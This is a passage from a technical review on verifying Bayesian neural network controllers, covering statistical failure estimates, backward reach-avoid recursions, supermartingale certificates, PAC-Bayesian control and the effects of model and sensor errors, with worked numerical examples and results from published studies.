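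Sharma and colleagues prove that randomness before the last layer avoids this limit. With enough ordinary hidden units, one random offset per output is enough to approximate any continuous distribution of outputs. Suppose that a hidden unit outputs a random number b with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and that later units compute

u = −1 + max(0, 100(b − 10) + 1) − max(0, 100(b − 10) − 1)

The action is −1 if b is below 9.99 and 1 if b is above 10.01, so the car swerves left about half the time and right about half the time.

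Random offsets also make verification easier. If the other weights are fixed, a random offset behaves like an extra input with a known range, and no layer multiplies two unknowns, so verifiers for ordinary networks apply directly. With one random offset, a box of radius 3 keeps 99.7% of the posterior. In the swerving example, though, any box around the mean includes b = 10, for which the car drives straight into the obstacle. The safe set needs a separate interval on each side of b = 10, and if the controller redraws the offset during the manoeuvre, switching sides midway must be safe too.

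A low-rank network reduces the number of random quantities without fixing any layer. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write an m × n weight matrix as ABᵀ, where A and B each have r columns and r is small. This cuts the number of random entries from mn to r(m + n), or from 65,536 to 4,096 for a 256 × 256 layer with r = 8. Their networks predicted about as well as groups of five separately trained networks while using up to 33 times fewer parameters, although the groups were sometimes better on data similar to the training data.

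The reduction in weights is slight for the small controllers in the two verification papers. A layer with two inputs and 16 hidden units has 32 weights, and only r = 1 reduces that number, to 18. Every hidden unit would then have to respond to the same combination of angle and velocity. The weights would also no longer be independent Gaussians, so the mass formula would apply to boxes of entries of A and B instead.

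Partial randomness is therefore a sensible default for a controller intended for verification, preferably with the random offsets in an early layer. But a higher mass does not by itself mean a safer controller. In the example with 16 weights, concentrating the same spread of actions in one weight raises the mass of the largest safe box from 0.00006 to 0.997, while the probability of an unacceptable action stays at 0.3%.

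## How likely is failure over a limited run if no weights are excluded?

Failure is usually possible when a controller draws its weights from the whole posterior, so one can show at most that it is unlikely. For runs of limited length, one can either simulate many runs and count the failures, or compute a guaranteed bound on the probability of failure by working backwards from the last step.

### Counting failures in simulated runs

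Statistical verification treats each run as a toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with unknown probability p. An engineer picks a starting state at random, draws weights by the same rule as the real controller, simulates a fixed number of steps and records whether the system became unsafe. After n independent runs, the share of failures is an estimate of p. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that many papers file under Chernoff bounds, this estimate is within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ if

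n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the failure probability to within one percentage point at 99% confidence (ε = δ = 0.01) takes about 26,500 runs. Halving the error quadruples this number, while raising the confidence to 99.99% less than doubles it. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, and the simulator can be a black box.

The formula holds for every p, so its bound is loose when failures are rare. The scalar system x(t+1) = (1.5 − w) x(t) fails in about 0.8% of runs if the controller draws a new weight at every step. In 26,500 runs, there would be about 212 failures. With that count, the formula shows only that p is below 1.8%, while an exact binomial calculation puts p between about 0.67% and 0.95%.

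Cardelli and colleagues use fewer samples by deciding during sampling when to stop. They use a bound by Pascal Massart that requires fewer samples when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Since the probability is not known in advance, they recompute a confidence interval for it after each sample and stop once the interval is good enough. With ε = δ = 0.075, the fixed formula requires 292 networks, while theirs requires at most 171 if the interval lies below 0.1. The reduction matters because a verifier has to analyse each sampled network. Their networks, one of which has over four million weights, classify images and do not control a plant.

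*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole closed-loop runs of a network that imitates a model predictive controller. It uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin shrinks when the outcomes vary little. If no run fails, the usual form of this inequality needs about 1,240 runs to show with 99% confidence that p is below 1%. For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact calculation needs only 459 runs.

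### Ruling out very rare failures

If every run fails with probability p, then n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a p of 10⁻⁸ or more at 99% confidence, this must be at most 0.01, so

n ≈ ln(100) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 460 million

without a single failure. This is the rate that Zeng and colleagues cite as a target for autonomous driving. For the pendulum, 460 million runs of ten seconds come to 92 billion evaluations of a tiny network, which a graphics card could probably finish within hours. A driving simulator that runs in real time would need 146 years of computing for the same number of ten-second runs.

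Passing the test is also much harder than meeting the target. A controller with a failure rate of exactly one in 100 million runs has only a 1% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, it must fail at most about once in four billion runs. Allowing one failure raises the required number of runs to 664 million. The engineer must choose this allowance in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the controller passes would invalidate the stated confidence.

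Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by making dangerous draws more common. In the two-unit pendulum network, the weight from h₁ to u is positive in about one draw in 2,300. A simulation could draw it from a Gaussian centred on 0 instead of −1, so that half the draws are positive, and multiply each result by the ratio of the true probability density to the altered one. The estimate remains correct on average. With 65 random weights and 200 steps, however, these ratios can vary so much that a few runs determine most of the estimate.

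### A simulated car that steers from camera images

Michelmore and colleagues used statistical verification on a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single network receives a 64 × 48 pixel greyscale image from a front camera and outputs a probability for each range of steering angles. Only its last few layers have random weights. They trained these layers in three ways, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout.

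The car always applies the most probable steering angle, so the probability of failure comes from variation in the simulated world. The figures therefore do not estimate the risk of sampling one network and using it to steer.

In the main test, the car starts about ten metres before a roundabout and should take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. All the training data came from clear weather at noon, while the tests included other lighting and weather conditions. The estimates have a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, which takes 738 runs.

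| Training method | Estimated probability of a safe run | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 | Failures came mainly from veering into the centre lane |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 | Paths spread widely |
| Dropout, without rain | 0.87 | No failures in the training conditions |
| Dropout, with rain | 0.58 | Failed badly in the rain |

The two dropout figures show how much such an estimate depends on the test conditions. The drop from 0.87 to 0.58 is what one would expect if a third of the runs took place in rain and all of those failed, since 0.58 is two thirds of 0.87. If so, the same controller would score 0.78 in a place where it rains a tenth of the time. Dropout was the only method without failures in the training conditions, so it would have ranked first if tested only in those conditions.

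### Using uncertainty as a collision warning

Michelmore and colleagues also tested whether the BNN's uncertainty can warn of a collision. For each image, the system draws networks from the posterior and estimates the share whose steering angle is close to the chosen one. They call this share the decision confidence. It triggers two warnings:

- Below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator.
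- Below 0.6, it brakes and the operator has to take over.

Even if the confidence is at least 0.7, the car slows down when the mutual information exceeds 0.45. Mutual information measures how much the sampled networks disagree about the probabilities of the steering angles.

The test car starts 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the BNN trained by variational inference had an estimated safety of 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them, again with a margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, its estimated safety with the warnings was 1.00, and it issued no requests for the operator to take over.

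The improvement is large partly because the network controls only the steering, and the warning system also lets the car brake. A rule that always braked would also have prevented the collisions, so the more informative result is that the car kept driving in familiar conditions. Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose in simulated approaches to the obstacle, so the 0.90 may not hold for a different kind of obstacle.

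Estimating the confidence also takes computing time while the car is moving. Keeping the error within 0.05, half the gap between the two thresholds, with 95% confidence takes 738 sampled networks per image. Because the early layers are fixed, the car can evaluate them once per image and repeat only the last few layers for each sampled network.

### Working backwards from the last step

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of success that involves no statistical error in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). They extended the method in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2024 journal article. In both papers, the BNN is a model of the plant learned from data, and the controller is fixed. A run succeeds if it satisfies a reach-avoid property, meaning that it reaches a goal region within N steps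 and stays in a safe region until then.

Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At the last step, V_N is 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else. At earlier steps it is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states. In the remaining states,

V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) p(x′ | x, π_k(x)) dx′

which is the value one step later, averaged over every state x′ that the plant might move to. Starting from V_N, one can work back to V₀.

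Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a BNN. Wicker and colleagues therefore divide the state space into cells and compute, for each cell q, a number K_k(q) that is no greater than V_k(x) for any x in the cell. For one cell and one step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It bounds the controller's actions over the whole cell.
2. It builds weight boxes around draws from the posterior, as in the 2020 method, and for each box encloses every possible next state, for all states in the cell, all weights in the box and all noise up to a limit.
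3. It keeps the weight box if every cell that the enclosure touches has a K_{k+1} of at least some threshold v.
4. After many draws, it sets K_k(q) = v · ηⁿ · M, where M is the posterior mass of the kept boxes, n is the number of state variables, and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within the limit.

A higher threshold guarantees a larger K but counts less of the posterior. Suppose that 60% of the posterior leads from a cell to cells with a K of 0.9, and another 30% leads to cells with a K of 0.7. Ignoring noise, a threshold of 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a threshold of 0.7 gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Using both levels gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.75. The theory allows any number of levels, but the published algorithm uses a single threshold for simplicity.

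If Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produced the posterior, no boxes are necessary. The tool checks each sampled network with its weights fixed, and M is the share that pass.

The noise factor can greatly lower the bound. Wicker and colleagues set η to 0.99, so with four state variables each step multiplies the bound by at most 0.961. By this formula, the bound is at most 0.67 for a state ten steps from the goal and at most 0.13 for one 50 steps away. Setting η to 0.99999 would make the noise range 1.7 times as wide but would lower the bound by only 0.2% over 50 steps.

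### Results with learned plant models

In the journal article's main tests, a point mass moves in a plane towards a goal, past obstacles arranged in one of three layouts. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities, and a BNN with 50 hidden units models its motion. Wicker and colleagues first certified a controller they had trained by reinforcement learning. They then built a second controller by trying 100 actions in each cell at each step and keeping the action with the highest bound.

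| Layout | Controller | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Share of cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| One obstacle | Optimised | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Three obstacles | Optimised | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Zigzag | Optimised | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

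Choosing actions to raise the bound increased its average by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8 and also improved success in simulation. The article's introduction gives a factor of eight to nine, which does not match these figures. Certification over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and optimising the controller took eight hours.

One of the averages is hard to reconcile with the published formula. With one obstacle, the optimised controller's bound averages 0.789 over all cells. Only 80.8% of cells have a bound above zero, so the average among those is 0.976. The noise factor limits the bound to 0.961 in every cell outside the goal. The figures could agree only if at least 40% of the cells with a bound above zero were in the goal and nearly all the others were one step away. It is more likely that the calculation treated noise differently from the formula, or that the average covers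 a different set of cells.

The quality of the plant model also affects the bounds. For the learned controller with one obstacle, the average bound was 0.40 when Wicker and colleagues trained the BNN by variational inference and 0.21 when they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The variational BNN's uncertainty about the plant was five to ten times lower. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, so its higher bound may reflect overconfidence rather than a safer system.

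In a separate test, the average bound fell from 0.81 with one hidden layer to 0.76 with two and 0.62 with three. Taking more samples raised the three-layer average to 0.87 and increased the running time by half, so most of the drop seems to have come from too few samples rather than from depth itself.

The 2021 paper includes larger systems. For a hovercraft starting near its goal, the average bound was 0.67 for the learned controller and 0.97 for the optimised one, while all simulated runs succeeded with both. The test of the largest system, a car with 25 state variables, covers only a single step. Covering N steps for a system with n state variables, each divided into m cells, takes about N·mⁿ checks, which would be infeasible for this car even with ten cells per variable.

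### When the BNN is the controller

The recursion needs little change if the controller draws new weights at every step and the plant's equations are known. Each weight box gives a range of actions instead of a range of next states, and the tool passes this range through the equations. If the plant has no noise, the factor ηⁿ disappears.

The scalar system shows how this works. Its weight w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, runs start at x = 0.9, and |x| must stay below 1. Let the inner cell contain the states with |x| ≤ 0.5 and the outer cell those with 0.5 < |x| ≤ 0.9, and count anything further out as a failure. From anywhere in the outer cell, 58.8% of the posterior leads to the inner cell and another 38.9% leads at worst back to the outer one. From the inner cell, 97.7% leads back to the inner cell and nearly all the rest leads at worst to the outer one. With t steps left, the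 bounds are therefore

K_outer(t) = 0.588 K_inner(t − 1) + 0.389 K_outer(t − 1)

K_inner(t) = 0.977 K_inner(t − 1) + 0.023 K_outer(t − 1)

Both start at 1. For runs from 0.9, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.977 for one step, 0.93 for 50 steps and 0.43 for 1,000. The true probability is about 0.992 even for very long runs. The bound keeps falling because the calculation treats every state in a cell as if it were at the cell's worst point, so it does not account for how far the state has already shrunk. Smaller cells reduce this error.

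*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz et al., 2021) uses a similar recursion for random plants with ordinary neural network controllers, and applies it to aircraft collision avoidance. A verifier lists every action the network could choose somewhere in a cell, and the recursion uses the worst one. The method splits any cell with more than one listed action, so only the borders between actions need small cells. Using the worst action would be useless for most BNN controllers, because almost any action can come from some draw of the weights. Weighting the actions by posterior mass avoids this problem, and the two methods could be combined for a BNN that controls a random plant.

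The recursion is not valid for a controller that draws its weights once per run, because it averages over the whole posterior at every step, which is correct only if each step uses a new draw. With small enough cells, it could prove that the scalar system stays safe for 50 steps with probability 0.985. This would be false for a controller that keeps one draw, which stays safe with probability of about 0.978.

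If the controller draws its weights once per run, the tool has to follow each weight box through the entire run. If the system stays safe for every fixed weight vector in the box, the box's whole mass counts towards the probability of safety. Any safe weight set meets this condition, so a controller that draws once from the full posterior is safe with a probability of at least the set's posterior mass. This mass was 0.95 to 0.98 for the six nonlinear systems of Zeng and colleagues. If the controller drew new weights at every step, a mass of 0.95 would be of little use, because the chance that 200 draws in a row all fall in the set is 0.00004.

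Another option is to add the random weights to the state as variables that never change. The recursion is then valid when the weights are drawn once per run. This is practical if the network has one random offset, but not if it has 65 random weights, because each one adds a dimension to the grid.

### Choosing between simulation and recursion

| | Simulation | Backward recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the guarantee | Holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99% | Certain for the given model and posterior, apart from rounding errors |
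| Starting states | An average over a chosen distribution | Every state in each cell |
| Horizon | The length of the simulated runs | A fixed number of steps, with a bound that usually weakens as the number grows |
| Cost | Grows as the failures to be ruled out become rarer | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Sampling rule | Any | New weights at every step |

If 1% of starting states always lead to failure, a simulation that picks starting states evenly will give a 99% probability of safety, while the recursion would give the cells containing the failing states a bound of zero on that probability.

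For a system with two or three state variables, an engineer can use both the recursion and simulation, and the gap between the two results shows how conservative the recursion is. For a car that steers from camera images, simulation is the only option.

### Newer bounds for random systems

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, avoid the grid by replacing the table of cell values with a polynomial R(x, i) for each number i of remaining steps. R may be at most 1 + αᵢ in the goal and at most αᵢ in unsafe states. Elsewhere, it may exceed its expected value one step later by at most αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ. If R(x, H) is at least γ on the initial set, the probability of success within H steps is at least

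γ − α_H − (β₁ + … + β_H)

The allowances αᵢ and βᵢ are necessary because the true probability at the last step jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the goal, and no polynomial can match a jump exactly. Sum-of-squares optimisation computes the polynomials and the allowances together.

In a test over 50 steps, an earlier method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.35 with a polynomial of degree 6, and needed degree 18 to reach 0.61. Mazouz and colleagues used a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each step and proved a probability of at least 0.78. For an aircraft model with three state variables, a single polynomial of degree 20 gave no guarantee over 20 steps, while separate polynomials of degree 6 gave a guarantee of at least 0.99 over 30 steps, computed in 19 minutes.

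The method assumes polynomial dynamics and independent noise at each step, so it does not apply directly to a BNN controller with ReLUs. It could work for a controller that randomizes only its last layer and draws new weights at every step. For the pendulum, 16 fixed hidden units divide the plane of angles and velocities into at most 137 regions, and within each region the action is a polynomial in the state and the random weights. If the plant is also polynomial, the method's assumptions would hold within each region, except for the torque limit.

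Other recent work changes what the recursion has to cover. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives each transition between cells a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For a BNN controller, one could estimate these ranges from sampled weights, which would avoid weight boxes but make the guarantee statistical. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) leaves the motion to a model predictive controller and uses the recursion only to choose the reference signal that controller follows. This kept the bounds valid for a quadcopter model with 12 state variables, but the method designs a controller and cannot check an existing BNN.

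*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses the case of one draw per run. It tests every controller in a finite library on multiple runs, then uses the average costs to choose a probability distribution over the library and compute a statistical bound on the expected cost. The system draws one controller from this distribution for each new run. The weights may be any real numbers as long as the library is finite, so the networks that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces could serve as the library. However, the bound is on the average cost over all draws, so it can be low even if a few networks are dangerous.

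## Can the probability of failure be bounded for all time?

Bounds on the probability of failure over a limited run usually weaken as the run gets longer. Some BNN controllers are certain to fail eventually, so no method can avoid this weakening for them. For others, a single function of the state bounds the probability of failure over an unlimited run.

### When failure is certain

Suppose the controller draws new weights at every step, and every safe state has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of leading to an unsafe one at the next step. The probability of surviving T steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵀ, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the system will eventually fail however small p is.

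A Gaussian offset on the network's output is enough to make eventual failure certain. For example, suppose the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) is unsafe once |x| reaches 1, and the action u(t) is only an offset, drawn independently at each step with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The safest state is x = 0, but even there an offset beyond ±1, or four standard deviations, makes the system unsafe. This has a probability of about 0.00006 per step, so at 20 steps per second, at most half of all runs last longer than about nine minutes. With a standard deviation of 0.125, most runs would last more than a century, but they would still eventually fail.

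Limiting the action can remove the problem. With |u| at most 0.4, this plant is certain to stay safe from any start with |x| up to 0.9. The pendulum's motor limit does not help, because five full pushes in one direction take an upright rod at rest past the speed limit of 2. If the output has a Gaussian offset, every safe state has at least a fixed positive chance of leading to failure within a fixed number of steps, so the same argument applies to blocks of steps instead of single steps.

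The argument does not hold when a bad draw of the weights does less harm in some states than in others. This is why the scalar system x(t+1) = (1.5 − w) x(t) has only about a 0.8% chance of ever failing. From x = 0.1, immediate failure would require a weight below −8.5, which is 38 standard deviations from the mean. The argument also does not hold if the controller draws its weights once per run, because the steps are then dependent.

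*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) considers plants with noise added to the state. It notes that if the noise is unbounded, the probability of failure over unlimited time is "trivially 1", and gives bounds only for a fixed number of steps. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about systems with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, but adds that such a system may still have a good chance of reaching a target before it fails.

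### A function that does not increase on average

An ordinary barrier certificate proves that no trajectory can cross a boundary. For a random system, a weaker condition on averages gives a bound on the probability of failure. Let V be a function of the state such that:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
3. From every safe state x, the average value of V one step later is at most V(x).

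A supermartingale is a random quantity that never increases on average, so V is called a supermartingale certificate, or stochastic barrier certificate. If the system starts in state x₀, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most V(x₀).

We can prove this by tracking the value of V along a run and freezing it as soon as the run becomes unsafe. The frozen value still does not increase on average, so its mean after T steps is at most V(x₀). It is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every run that has failed, so its mean is at least the probability of failure within T steps. So that probability is at most V(x₀). This bound does not depend on T, so it also holds for all time. This result is called Ville's inequality. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with 10 cents, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding a dollar.

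For the scalar system, one certificate is V(x) = 0.025x⁸ for |x| < 1 and V(x) = 1 otherwise. The third condition is hardest to meet just inside the limit, where V is about 0.025. From there, the next state is unsafe with a probability of 2.3%, which contributes 0.023 to the average. The safe outcomes contribute about 0.001, so the average is about 0.024, which is low enough. At x = 0.9, V is 0.011, so the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 98.9%. The backward recursion with two cells could guarantee only 43% for 1,000 steps. V(x) = x²⁰ also meets all three conditions, but its bound on the probability of failure from x = 0.9 is 12%.

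If failure is certain, V must be at least 1 at every starting state, so no certificate gives a useful bound. A finite-horizon version can still help. It lets the average of V rise by up to β per step. V plus β times the number of remaining steps then does not increase on average, so the probability of failure within H steps is at most

V(x₀) + βH

This bound becomes useless after at most 1/β steps.

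### Learned certificates for random plants

Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as V for plants with random noise. The controllers in this work are ordinary networks, which always give the same action in the same state.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with at least a chosen probability p, a system reaches a target without entering the unsafe set on the way. The proof uses a nonnegative function V that is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. Until the system reaches the target, V must fall by at least some ε > 0 per step on average, which prevents the system from wandering forever. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the system reaches the target. For safety over unlimited time, one can remove the target and set ε to zero, since a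 nonnegative function cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever.

Their tool uses the usual loop of learner and verifier. The verifier checks a grid of states and adds a margin to cover the states in between. This margin grows with the grid spacing and with the steepness of V, the controller and the plant. To bound the average of V over the noise, the verifier divides the noise distribution into cells, multiplies each cell's probability by an upper bound on V computed with interval arithmetic for that cell, and adds up the results.

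The learner adjusts both the controller and V. In one experiment, Žikelić and colleagues fixed the controllers after brief initial training, and the search failed on all three test problems. The learner certified 96.7% for a linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance when it could adjust the same controllers, but it still failed on the pendulum. Their main results therefore show that training can produce a certifiable controller, which is easier than certifying one that someone else has trained.

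Certifying a probability close to 1 requires a very steep V. For 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 on the initial set to a million on the unsafe set, which requires an extremely fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. It also computes tighter bounds on the steepness of the networks. With both changes, the method certified 99.9999% on four systems with two state variables, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. Badings, Koops and colleagues' own version of the earlier method took 12 minutes to certify 80% for the pendulum and could not reliably certify 90% within half an hour. With four state variables, the new method certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

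Mathiesen and colleagues use the finite-horizon version. They bound V between linear functions in each cell of the state space, which makes it easy to average over additive noise. On a linear system, their result was barely better than that of sum-of-squares polynomials and took hours instead of minutes. For a model of Dubins' car, the polynomials gave no useful bound.

| Method | System | State variables | What the bound covers | Certified probability |
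|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Linear system | 2 | Reaching the target safely | 0.933 |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Reaching the target safely | 0.921 |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Collision avoidance | 2 | Reaching the target safely | 0.904 |
| Badings and colleagues | The same three and a harder linear task | 2 | Reaching the target safely | 0.999999 |
| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | Reaching the target safely | 0.999999 |
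| Badings and colleagues | Planar robot | 3 | Reaching the target safely | 0.9999 |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | Linear system | 2 | Staying safe for a fixed number of steps | 0.99997 |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | Polynomial system | 2 | Staying safe for a fixed number of steps | 0.992 |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | Dubins' car | 3 | Staying safe for a fixed number of steps | 0.870 |

These guarantees depend on how the noise can move the state. Cao and colleagues point out that the proof by Žikelić and colleagues assumes a region that the plant cannot leave, whatever the noise does. If the noise is Gaussian and acts directly on the state, no bounded region has this property. Mathiesen and colleagues handle Gaussian noise by setting V to zero outside a bounded state space. But their bound then omits runs that jump straight out of that space, although their definition of safety counts such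 runs as failures.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous time. Its guarantee also requires the system to remain in the target after reaching it. One of its examples is a randomly disturbed pendulum with a neural network controller.

### Averaging over the weights

A BNN controller fits the same theory if its weights take the place of the noise. With new weights at every step, the third condition becomes

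∫ V(f(x, π_w(x))) q(w) dw ≤ V(x)

for every safe state x, where q is the posterior that the controller samples from. No published method appears to check this condition for a BNN controller. Lechner and colleagues avoid the average by discarding weights outside a safe set.

The main difficulty is the number of random weights. Noise in a plant often has only two or three components, so a tool can cut its distribution into cells. Even cutting the range of each of 65 weights in half would give 2⁶⁵ cells, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, for every grid point.

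A few large weight boxes would need less computation, but they leave some of the posterior uncovered. If the tool counts every uncovered weight vector as a failure, it assumes the same minimum chance of failure in every state. The argument for certain failure then applies again, and no useful V can exist. Over a finite horizon, the tool could instead add the uncovered probability to β. But with 97 weights, a box that misses only one draw in a million must extend 5.7 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and interval bounds over such a box would be very loose.

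It would be better to bound how much harm the extreme weights can do in each state. In the scalar system this is easy, because the next state is a linear function of w and any power of a Gaussian variable has a finite average. The output of a ReLU network grows no faster than products of its weights, with one weight from each layer, and powers of these products also have finite averages. Similar bounds should therefore exist for BNNs, though they may be too loose to be useful.

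Controllers with random weights only in the last layer are much easier to handle, because their action in any given state is Gaussian before any motor limit. If the hidden units output h₁(x), h₂(x), … and the last layer's weights have means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ, the action is

u = m(x) + s(x)Z

where m(x) = Σ μⱼhⱼ(x), s(x)² = Σ σⱼ²hⱼ(x)², and Z is a single standard Gaussian number. (The output offset counts as a weight on a unit that always equals 1.) The 17 random weights of the smaller pendulum controllers thus reduce to one random number per step, which existing tools could probably average over with some adaptation.

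An all-time bound is useful only if the controller's randomness does little harm where the plant settles. The two-unit pendulum network has no offsets, so it outputs exactly zero when the rod is upright and at rest, whatever its weights. Most networks do have offsets, and s(x) is usually positive at rest. If the random actions can still drive the plant out of the safe region, as they can with the pendulum, using the full posterior makes eventual failure certain. The engineer must then accept a bound over a finite horizon, draw the weights once per run, or restrict them to a safe set.

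### Learning a distribution over controllers

PAC-Bayesian control instead chooses the distribution over controllers to suit the guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" means that the bounds hold with a chosen confidence. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti et al., 2025) starts from a prior over controller parameters θ and S recorded sequences of disturbances. The posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−λ · cost), where the cost is the controller's average cost on the recorded sequences and λ sets how strongly the data count. Bayes' rule would leave the prior unchanged, because the disturbances do not depend on the controller and are therefore equally likely under every θ.

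The system draws one controller from this posterior and keeps it. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the draw, the controller's expected cost on new disturbances is at most

average cost on the data + (1/λ) ln(posterior density / prior density) + (1/λ) ln(1/δ) + λC²/(8S)

The second term penalises a posterior that fits the data by moving far from the prior. The bound applies to the individual controller drawn, as well as to the average over all draws.

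Boroujeni and colleagues use a family of neural network controllers in which every parameter value gives a stable closed loop, provided that the plant's equations are known and the plant is already stable or has a simple stabilising controller. Drawing parameters from an unbounded posterior therefore cannot make the loop unstable. Stability here means that disturbances with finite total energy produce trajectories with finite total energy, so the guarantee does not cover Gaussian noise that continues forever. A stable trajectory can still pass through an obstacle.

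In the main test, two robots have to pass through a narrow gap without hitting each other or an obstacle. The robots' starting state varies at random, and each controller learns from 32 examples. Collisions occurred in 0.65% to 0.91% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 5.3% for controllers trained only to minimise the cost on the data. The theorem does not guarantee these measured rates. It bounds the average of a cost that combines collision penalties with distance from the target and control effort, over 100 steps.

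In principle, the theorem could bound the collision probability if the cost were defined as 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise. With 32 examples, 90% confidence and the value of λ that Boroujeni and colleagues recommend, the last two terms of the bound alone add up to 0.19. Reducing their sum to 0.01 would take about 11,500 examples. The bound would still cover only a fixed number of steps, and Boroujeni and colleagues leave unlimited running time to future work.

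## What can still go wrong after a proof, and can the controller's uncertainty warn of it?

A safety proof applies to a set of equations, and the real plant may behave differently from them. Its sensors have errors, its processor rounds numbers, and actions can arrive late. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) lists imperfect perception and uncertain timing among the practical limits of modern autonomous systems.

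### When the plant differs from its model

In the scalar system from earlier, x(t+1) = (1.5 − w) x(t), no run from x = 0.9 reaches the limit of 1 if the controller draws w only between 0.5 and 1.5. But if the real plant multiplies the state by 1.6 instead of 1.5, a weight of 0.5 makes the state grow by 10% per step, and the run fails at the second step. With this plant, about 3.4% of runs fail if the controller keeps one draw for the whole run.

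The remedy is to prove safety for a range of plants. To cover every growth factor from 1.4 to 1.6, the weight box must shrink to the range 0.6 to 1.4, which contains 89% of weight draws instead of 95%. For piecewise-linear plants, the encoding that Lechner and colleagues use for uncertain weights could also handle uncertain plant coefficients.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) does this for ordinary neural networks that drive a car along a straight highway. Its formulas use symbols instead of numbers for quantities such as braking power, so one proof covers all permitted values. The guarantee holds for unlimited time, even if braking power and reaction time vary within bounds during the drive. Someone still has to choose bounds that match the real car, and a proof cannot check that they do.

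### When the sensors are wrong

A controller acts on the measured state, which can differ from the true one. Suppose the sensor in the scalar system always reads 0.05 too low and w is 0.5. The controller then pushes back too weakly, so x rises by 0.025 per step and reaches 1 after four steps, even though w is in the proven box. A proof that allows for errors of up to 0.05 in either direction requires w to be at least about 0.53.

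*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles such errors for general nonlinear plants by treating the measurement error as an adversary that can choose any value within its bounds at every moment. The method works backwards over a grid of states to compute how close the system can come to failure from each one. A second adversarial term can represent disturbances or errors in the plant model.

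In one example from Lin and colleagues, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and set bounds wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. They could prove the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the errors.

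The remaining 0.32% matters because the aircraft uses many images. If it took ten images per second and the errors were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. The proof does not cover such errors, though a single one may do no harm.

In a second example, a rover drives around obstacles in the dark while its position estimate gets worse. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the researchers' method found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

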